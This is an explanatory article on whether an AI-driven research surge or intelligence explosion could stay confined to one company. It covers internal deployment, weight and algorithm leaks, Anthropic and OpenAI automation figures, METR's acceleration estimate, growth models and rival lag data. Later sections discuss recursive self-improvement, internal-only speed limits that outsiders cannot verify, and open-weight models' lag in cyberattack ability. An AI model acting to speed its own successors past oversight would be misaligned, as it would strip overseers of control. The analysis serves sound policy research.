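# Whether a rapid AI capability surge could stay confined to one company

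## What would have to stay inside the company

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also use these models in their own research, and the models have become good enough at programming and running experiments to affect how fast that research goes. In a capability surge, AI systems doing AI research make one company's progress several times faster. In the extreme form, an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last one did. A surge is confined if it, its models and its methods stay inside the company where it began. Nobody has observed a surge from start to finish, so estimates of how long one could stay confined rest on indirect evidence, such as growth models, past thefts, commercial contracts and how quickly rivals have caught up before.

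### How AI speeds up AI research

Research at such a company runs in a loop. Someone has an idea for training a better model, writes code to try it, runs a small experiment and reads the result. What works goes into the next full-scale training run, which produces the next model. AI systems now take part in most of these steps. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes them writing research code, generating and filtering training data, and supplying the signal that rewards a model for good answers late in its training. Each better model can then do this work for the next one, so improvements can build on each other.

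A surge's speed is limited by people and by compute, the chips and running time available for training models, running experiments and serving customers. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process cannot go more than ten times faster, however fast the machines become (computer engineers call this Amdahl's law). Anthropic has reported that sessions of Claude, its family of models, spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human to respond. Compute is a limit because every new idea needs some of it for a test. Growth models address how far a surge could get on a fixed stock of chips.

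The model that does this work need not be available to the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. A slightly wider definition suits the question of confinement better. It covers a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the company ever releases it, because a model can keep speeding up research after its release.

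Companies routinely have better models internally than the ones they sell, because they spend months testing a model before release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the world's leading school mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months. Companies also hold models back deliberately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that his company had kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so; the remark appears in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. Companies have a competitive motive too, which Stix and colleagues think is likely to grow. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable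 labour that these firms employ, so a company with a model that can do their work has a reason not to sell it to rivals who would use it to catch up.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, roughly estimated the gap between public and internal models in early 2026. It measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR found that the best public models of February and March completed tasks of about 12 hours half the time, and judged that the companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. The uncertainty range for the public models is 5 to 61 hours, so this comparison is weak evidence of a gap. The difference is clearer at an 80% success rate, with about an hour and a half for public models (upper bound 2 hours 40 minutes) and three to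 four hours for internal ones.

### Four things that can get out

A surge could leak in several ways. Outsiders could learn that it is under way, gain use of the model, obtain its weights, or learn the algorithmic insights behind the model. Any one of these can happen without the others.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had given METR's staff access to its internal data, then redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster too. Rivals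 therefore know that the speed-up is possible but have not officially been told what drives it.

Outsiders can gain use of a model without getting a copy of it. In July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal language models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, an episode AI Frontiers lists among the industry's security failures. Someone with such access can put questions to a model and read the answers, but the model still runs on its owner's machines, and the owner can cut off access. The outsider keeps the answers, though, and with enough of them a rival can train its own model to imitate the original, a technique known as distillation.

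Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable chips, and the company can't recall a copy once it is out. There appears to be no publicly documented theft of a leading company's unreleased weights, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, illustrate what a thief would get. The download does not normally include the training data, the code that produced the model, or the lessons from failed experiments. Someone who stole weights during a surge would lack these too, and would have one generation of the model while the company moved on to the next.

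Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train better models with the same chips, and they are held in code, documents and people's heads. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design their models. According to AI Frontiers, the hacker did not take a model. Insights are of little use without the compute to apply them, but for a rival that has the compute, they may be more useful than the weights because they also apply to later models.

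In its recent security work, Anthropic treats model weights and algorithmic secrets as separate problems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. The secrets look harder to protect, because a company can keep weights in a few guarded places, but researchers have to know what they are working on.

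### Noticed, copied, matched

A surge could stop being confined to one company if outsiders learned of it, if they copied the model or its methods, or if a rival reached the same level through its own work. Leaked weights or insights would make copying possible. Outsiders who could only use the model could still copy it more slowly through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Even perfect security would not prevent a rival from reaching the same level independently, because that requires no leak.

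The comparison that decides the matter is between the time a surge needs and the time until each of these ends arrives. Let S be the time a company needs to get from the start of a surge to some level of capability that matters, and let N, C and M be the times until outsiders notice, copy and match. The surge stays wholly inside as far as that level only if

S < min(N, C, M).

If outsiders notice a surge before it ends but can't copy or match it in that time (N < S, with C and M both larger than S), the company loses secrecy but is still the only one with models that capable. The quantities also depend on each other. Once rivals know that a surge is possible, they may redirect their research, which shortens M. Spies may focus on the company, which shortens C, and a government that finds out may order a halt, which lengthens S. Past lags between companies are the natural starting point for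 estimating M, though they come from years without a surge.

N depends on what outsiders can see, which is mostly released products. Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications about automation show most clearly how much a company's own statements add to that.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Most of the published numbers come from those two companies, and Pistillo and colleagues collect many of them. Anthropic grades its research work on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of that work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. In over 90% of the work, the AI reached at least the step below, where it does large pieces under close direction. No category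 that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time, and by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

OpenAI reported in September that the running time of its agents far exceeded the total labour of its staff, while people still set the higher-level direction of research. In November it reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation.

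Companies measure all of this themselves. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies publish such figures voluntarily, at irregular intervals and each on its own metric, so Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 5.7. The measures also count activity, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. A share close to 100% leaves almost no room to show further change. Averages can also understate AI's role, since a company-wide 26% is compatible with AI already leading every step in a few lines of research, which is where one would expect a surge to begin.

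METR's study of Anthropic is the most extensive outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

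The estimate is less solid than the interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make part of the apparent speed-up an artefact. Overall, METR estimates a doubling, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Most of the reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, so readers cannot check them.

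A doubling falls short of the several-fold speed-up that makes a surge, but it does show how a surge could go unseen. The recent gains come from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The faster pace appears only when the internal models are included, and outsiders have those data points because Anthropic chose to share them.

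A doubled pace of capability growth also implies a much larger increase in research labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Her model treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a company uses it, so the growth rates of the two add up. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, assuming compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two count equally and experiments do not speed up, labour must rise by the square of the efficiency speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her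 guess for today to about 10 times.

Anthropic staff who used the best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The agreement is striking, but this figure comes from informal polls in which people judged their own output, and Cotra herself says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Anthropic has meanwhile changed its verdict. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier pace, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part, and still greater acceleration is likely if the trend continues. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a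 significant acceleration until after the event. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

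Anthropic may have crossed the threshold sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July were already past it, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean the other way. Cotra interprets the November evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. These disputes concern a few tenths on a growth rate. The admission of 2 November matters more for confinement, because a company that recognises its own acceleration late cannot give outsiders early warning of it, even if it wants to.

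Most recently, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. AI cannot yet do this, he wrote, "but it may be capable of it in the near future." Anthropic has adopted a small version of the limit. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. The rule covers only internal use, so nobody could tell from Anthropic's products whether the company was following it.

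## Models of how long a surge would take on a fixed stock of chips

How long a surge would have to stay confined to the company depends on how quickly AI research can speed itself up. Most of the theory concerns a company with a fixed stock of chips, because a surge might be over in months and new data centres take longer to build. All the progress then has to come from software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more out of the same chips. If such progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion.

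### Why progress accelerates or slows

Software efficiency, written A, is the amount of useful AI work that a company gets out of one chip. Research raises it, but with diminishing returns. The models sum this up in one number, r, which counts how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple the total to make software twice as efficient. With I for cumulative research input, and units chosen so that both start at 1,

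A = I^r.

As long as people do the research, the amount done each month depends on how many people the company employs. When AI does it, the amount depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. On fixed chips, then,

dI/dt = A = I^r, and so (dI/dt)/I = I^(r − 1).

The second equation gives the proportional growth rate of research. If r is above 1, that rate rises as research accumulates, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the rate falls, and each improvement takes longer than the last even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

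To double A, the company has to multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce also doubles each time, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last but has twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 0.89 times as long. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 6.3 times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and ten take about 25 times as long as the first.

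Putting this in months requires a starting speed. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. If AI researchers began by working five times faster, the first doubling would take 1.8 months. Ten doublings would then take 11 months at r = 1.2 and 44 months at r = 0.8. A fairly small difference in r could therefore determine whether a company has to keep its secret for less than a year or for nearly four years.

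The derivation assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In practice some of them would duplicate each other's work, which would slow both the acceleration and the fizzling out, although the dividing line would stay at r = 1. A more awkward assumption is that a larger number of researchers can make up for less talent. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

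Taken literally, the equation also has the absurd consequence that, at r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would happen, and he traces the problem to treating improvement as continuous. AI improves in rounds, and each round takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so capability cannot become infinite however much each round adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

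In the example above, the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 would take about 19 days, while training a new model from scratch takes months. The company could make quicker improvements by further training an existing model or building better software around it, but an improvement that needs a new model cannot speed up research until that model is trained. Training time therefore sets a minimum for S, the time a surge needs. If the level that matters is five generations away and each generation takes at least two months, a surge needs at least ten months to reach it, whatever the value of r.

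### Published estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that r might be high enough for such an explosion. They compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of software with how quickly research input had grown, and estimated values between 1 and 4. In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden chose 1.2, based on computer vision. Erdil and colleagues (2024) had found 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, produced the newest estimate in October 2026.

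| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range | Length of ten doublings, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 | |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.5 |
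| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 5.7 |
| Tadepalli | Several measures combined | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 8.2 |

The last column applies the formula above to the central values, assuming the first doubling takes 1.8 months. The resulting times for a thousandfold gain run from about six months to three years. Most of the ranges include 1, so it is unclear from these data whether progress would accelerate. Language models are the closest match to what the companies build and the only case where the whole range lies above 1, but they have the shortest history.

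Estimates of r rest on little data, and Tadepalli's is an example. When research input grows at a steady percentage rate, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles per year divided by the number of times research input does. Tadepalli measures research input by staff at the leading companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. The ratio is 1.07, and it would be 1 if efficiency had grown about 6% more slowly.

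The efficiency figure blends four estimates that differ widely. Tadepalli's preferred estimate is based on the falling price of achieving a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions with open-weight models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. At the other extreme, in a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, gains that did not depend on model size came to only about 9% a year. The estimates also cover different periods, with the price data running from April 2024 to November 2025.

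Tadepalli also adds a condition that earlier models left out. Cheaper AI labour does not speed up the tasks that only people can do, so progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over those tasks fast enough. To estimate that speed, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and assumes that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer. This implies that with each doubling, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The condition looks comfortably met, with an estimated ratio of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

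Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The companies presumably know their own rate much better than outsiders do, so they may be able to judge how long a surge would take when nobody else can.

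Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how large a surge would be as well as whether it would happen. This requires two more numbers, the speed-up when AI takes over research and how much software could still improve before reaching its limits. They think a software intelligence explosion is about 60% likely to fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely to fit in more than ten. Both probabilities assume a company has fully automated its research, which none has yet done.

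The ceiling is probably the weakest part of this forecast. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by asking people how far algorithms could exceed the efficiency of the human brain, and they describe the answers as especially speculative. Critics have replied that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range used in the forecast. A wider range would raise the chance of a very large explosion, because it would include higher possible ceilings. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

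### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

All of these estimates treat research labour as the scarce input, but testing ideas also uses chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. If a thousand AI researchers have to share the chips that a hundred people used before, much of their labour may be wasted. The AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments, and there are no public data on how companies divide chips between these two uses.

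The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. Suppose labour and experiments have equal weight in research, and a company increases its labour tenfold while its experiments stay the same. At σ = 1, which corresponds to the assumption in Cotra's estimate, the company does about 3.2 times as much research, and more labour would raise this without limit. At σ = 0.5, it does 1.8 times as much, and even unlimited labour would give no more than twice the original amount. At σ = 0, extra labour adds nothing.

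Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using changes in the relative prices of compute and researchers at AI companies. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a surge could go ahead on fixed chips. Their alternative model accounts for the growing cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models and gives a σ of about 0, so a surge would need a proportional increase in chips. They built the data on research compute and wages from limited sources. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive.

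Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, so research grows in proportion to A and still accelerates if r > 1. If experiments keep needing the same amount of compute, then with equal weights and σ = 1 research grows only with the square root of A, and r has to exceed 2. All the central estimates in the table are below 2.

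The dispute depends largely on whether results from small experiments also hold for large models. Running small experiments with less compute helps only if they do. If researchers have to test their ideas close to full size, and full size keeps growing, the saving disappears. The study of old model designs that Tadepalli draws on gives some support to the pessimists. It accounts for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which roughly 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Small tests would probably have understated the value of many of those changes. But AIs that choose experiments better than human researchers do would learn more from each one. Tadepalli leaves this possibility out of his model, though it plays a large part in some other forecasts.

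The dispute also affects the estimates of r. Companies were adding chips throughout the period the data cover, so dividing efficiency gains by staff growth overstates how much of the progress came from staff. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth in chips at about 3.3-fold a year and cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Using these figures to count research input as one-third staff and two-thirds chips lowers Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 0.85. This rough correction should not carry much weight, since total chips are a poor stand-in for chips used in experiments, but it shows that the choice of what to count can move r from above 1 to below 1.

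Tadepalli acknowledges that he leaves out experimental compute, so his 49% is too high if experiments turn out to be a serious constraint. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate needs experiments rather than more arguments about old data. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly.

### Feedback loops that are not yet strong enough

The September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues takes a different route, which avoids having to know exactly how labour and chips combine. It multiplies three quantities:

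(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability).

Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on the product of three quantities. The first is the return to research, r, with chips counted as part of research input. The second is how much a more capable AI adds to research, and the third is how much gains in algorithmic efficiency add to AI capability. If the product exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but the effect fades unless something else, such as more chips, sustains it.

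The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product passes 1 when each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived has been around 9% a point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for the product to pass 1, but they think it has been getting stronger.

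In July, two co-authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, had described the calibration as "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also predates METR's November findings at Anthropic, where staff judged themselves about 12 times as productive with AI. Gains that large could make the 9% out of date, although these self-reports are the same weak kind of evidence.

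An acceleration could also start and then stop, which the paper calls a growth spurt. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. If training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a limit, as when a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest. A company might mistake several months of very fast progress for the start of an explosion. A spurt would be easier to confine to one company than a full explosion because it would end sooner, but the company would also gain less from it.

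The loops considered so far run entirely inside the company. Another runs through revenue, as better AI brings in more money to buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that this loop and the research loop reinforce each other, so growth can become explosive even when neither loop would be enough alone. A surge that depends on revenue would be harder to confine, because the company would have to sell something to outsiders to keep it going.

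### What a lead is worth during a surge

A surge widens a company's lead over its rivals. If the leader is L months ahead when its surge begins and then moves at s times the ordinary pace, it gains s × L months of ordinary progress by the time a rival at the ordinary pace reaches the point where the surge began. A company four months ahead and moving at ten times the ordinary pace gains about forty months of progress, which would take the rival more than three years to match at its old speed.

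This holds only if the speed-up applies to progress as a whole. Tadepalli cites an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, with the rest coming from more compute. On fixed chips, a tenfold speed-up in software alone would make total progress only about 4.6 times as fast, so a four-month lead would be worth about 18 months. Davidson and Houlden's central forecast is for total progress. It predicts more than three years of progress in under a year, which implies an average of more than three times the usual speed. At that speed, a four-month lead is worth a year or more.

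Over four months, r makes little difference. If the surge begins at five times the ordinary speed of software research, the company gains about 22 months of ordinary software progress in that time at r = 1.2, and about 18 months at r = 0.8. The gap becomes large only over many doublings. So for a company with a short lead, the size of the initial speed-up probably matters more than whether the acceleration can sustain itself. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of speed, which would produce eight months of ordinary progress in four.

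If a rival reaches the point where the leader's surge began, and its own AI can then do the same research on the same number of chips, it follows the same path four months behind. The gap in capability may become enormous, and Ord warns that a surge would favour winner-take-all outcomes, but the gap in time stays at four months. If both companies then run into the same ceiling, the gap in capability closes as well. Pistillo and colleagues quote the companies' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". In these models, that can happen only if the leader uses its temporary advantage to stop others following, or if rivals cannot start surges of their own.

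More chips would let a rival catch up with the leader. In the simple model, a company with twice the leader's chips runs twice as many AI researchers and completes each doubling in half the time. If it starts four months after the leader, it draws level eight months after the leader began, whatever the value of r.

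## Measurements of how far rivals trail the leader

A four-month lead, as in these examples, is close to what rivals have had to make up in recent years. Researchers measure a rival's lag by scoring many models on the same tests and comparing when different companies' models reached the same score. Almost all published lags compare released models, so they are only a rough guide to M, the time until a rival matches a surging company.

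### How long a model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has recorded the date of every change of lead on its Capabilities Index since GPT-4. The index draws on more than 50 benchmarks, and a model takes the lead if it scores higher than every earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led longest, for 98 days.

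Seven weeks understates how long companies have led, because a company's new model sometimes replaces its own earlier one in the lead. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days in all, from September 2024 to March 2025. A company that loses the lead can also take a long time to regain it. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic, which led in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not lead again until Claude Fable 5, two years later.

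Some changes of lead are tiny, though. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of lead, even one smaller than the measurement error. Fable 5 took the top place with 161 points against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February 2026, scored 155.3 and 155.9, and the uncertainty range on each score was about 11 points wide.

A company's apparent position can also change quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 157 in February 2026. In early September its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also scored 157, a level OpenAI had reached by March, so Google looked about six months behind. On 13 October Google released Gemini 4 Argon. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 166 and tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then six weeks old. The September comparison was a poor test of what Google could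 build because Flash is its line of smaller, cheaper models, but outsiders had nothing newer to test.

### The lag of open-weight models

Most published measurements of the lag are for open-weight models, which anyone can test. Most developers of these models have fewer chips than the leading companies, so the measurements suggest how fast a rival with less computing power can follow.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of re-estimates made from resampled benchmark scores. If its central score has to be higher, the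 average lag rises to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average of three months. It also estimates that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The true lag is probably somewhat longer than Epoch AI's estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

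Another method counts back from the day a company publishes a model's weights to the release of the first closed model with the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

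Looking back in this way gives the time since the leader passed the point the rival has now reached. It doesn't give M, the time the rival still needs to reach the leader's present position, which nobody can measure until the rival gets there. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already ahead by then, with 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51.

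### Lags in hacking ability

General indices average over many skills, but a surge might matter most for a few dangerous ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

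The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The upper figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. The best-known one has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

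Newer figures do not show the gap closing any further. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
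|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and best models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and best models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
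| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | November 2026 | 2 months at release |

A model can be close behind the leader in general and far behind in one skill. Raschka puts Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at release. It did much worse than its American rivals in cyber skills, which AISI and its American counterpart tested together for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

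Other tests suggest smaller gaps. The evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek open-weight model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to get from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

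### How rivals caught up with GPT-4, o1 and Mythos

GPT-4 led for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus beat it, the longest lead on record. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and did so with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Raschka's method puts the same family's 405B model only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, because by then it matched a much newer closed model. Both figures can be right, but the longer one is more relevant to how long GPT-4 went unmatched by open-weight models.

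Scale was probably a large part of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released four months after GPT-4, used about one twenty-sixth as many. By December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a model that scored seven points above GPT-4 with about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. A rival that lacks the computing power to match a model today may be able to match it a year or two later because training methods have improved.

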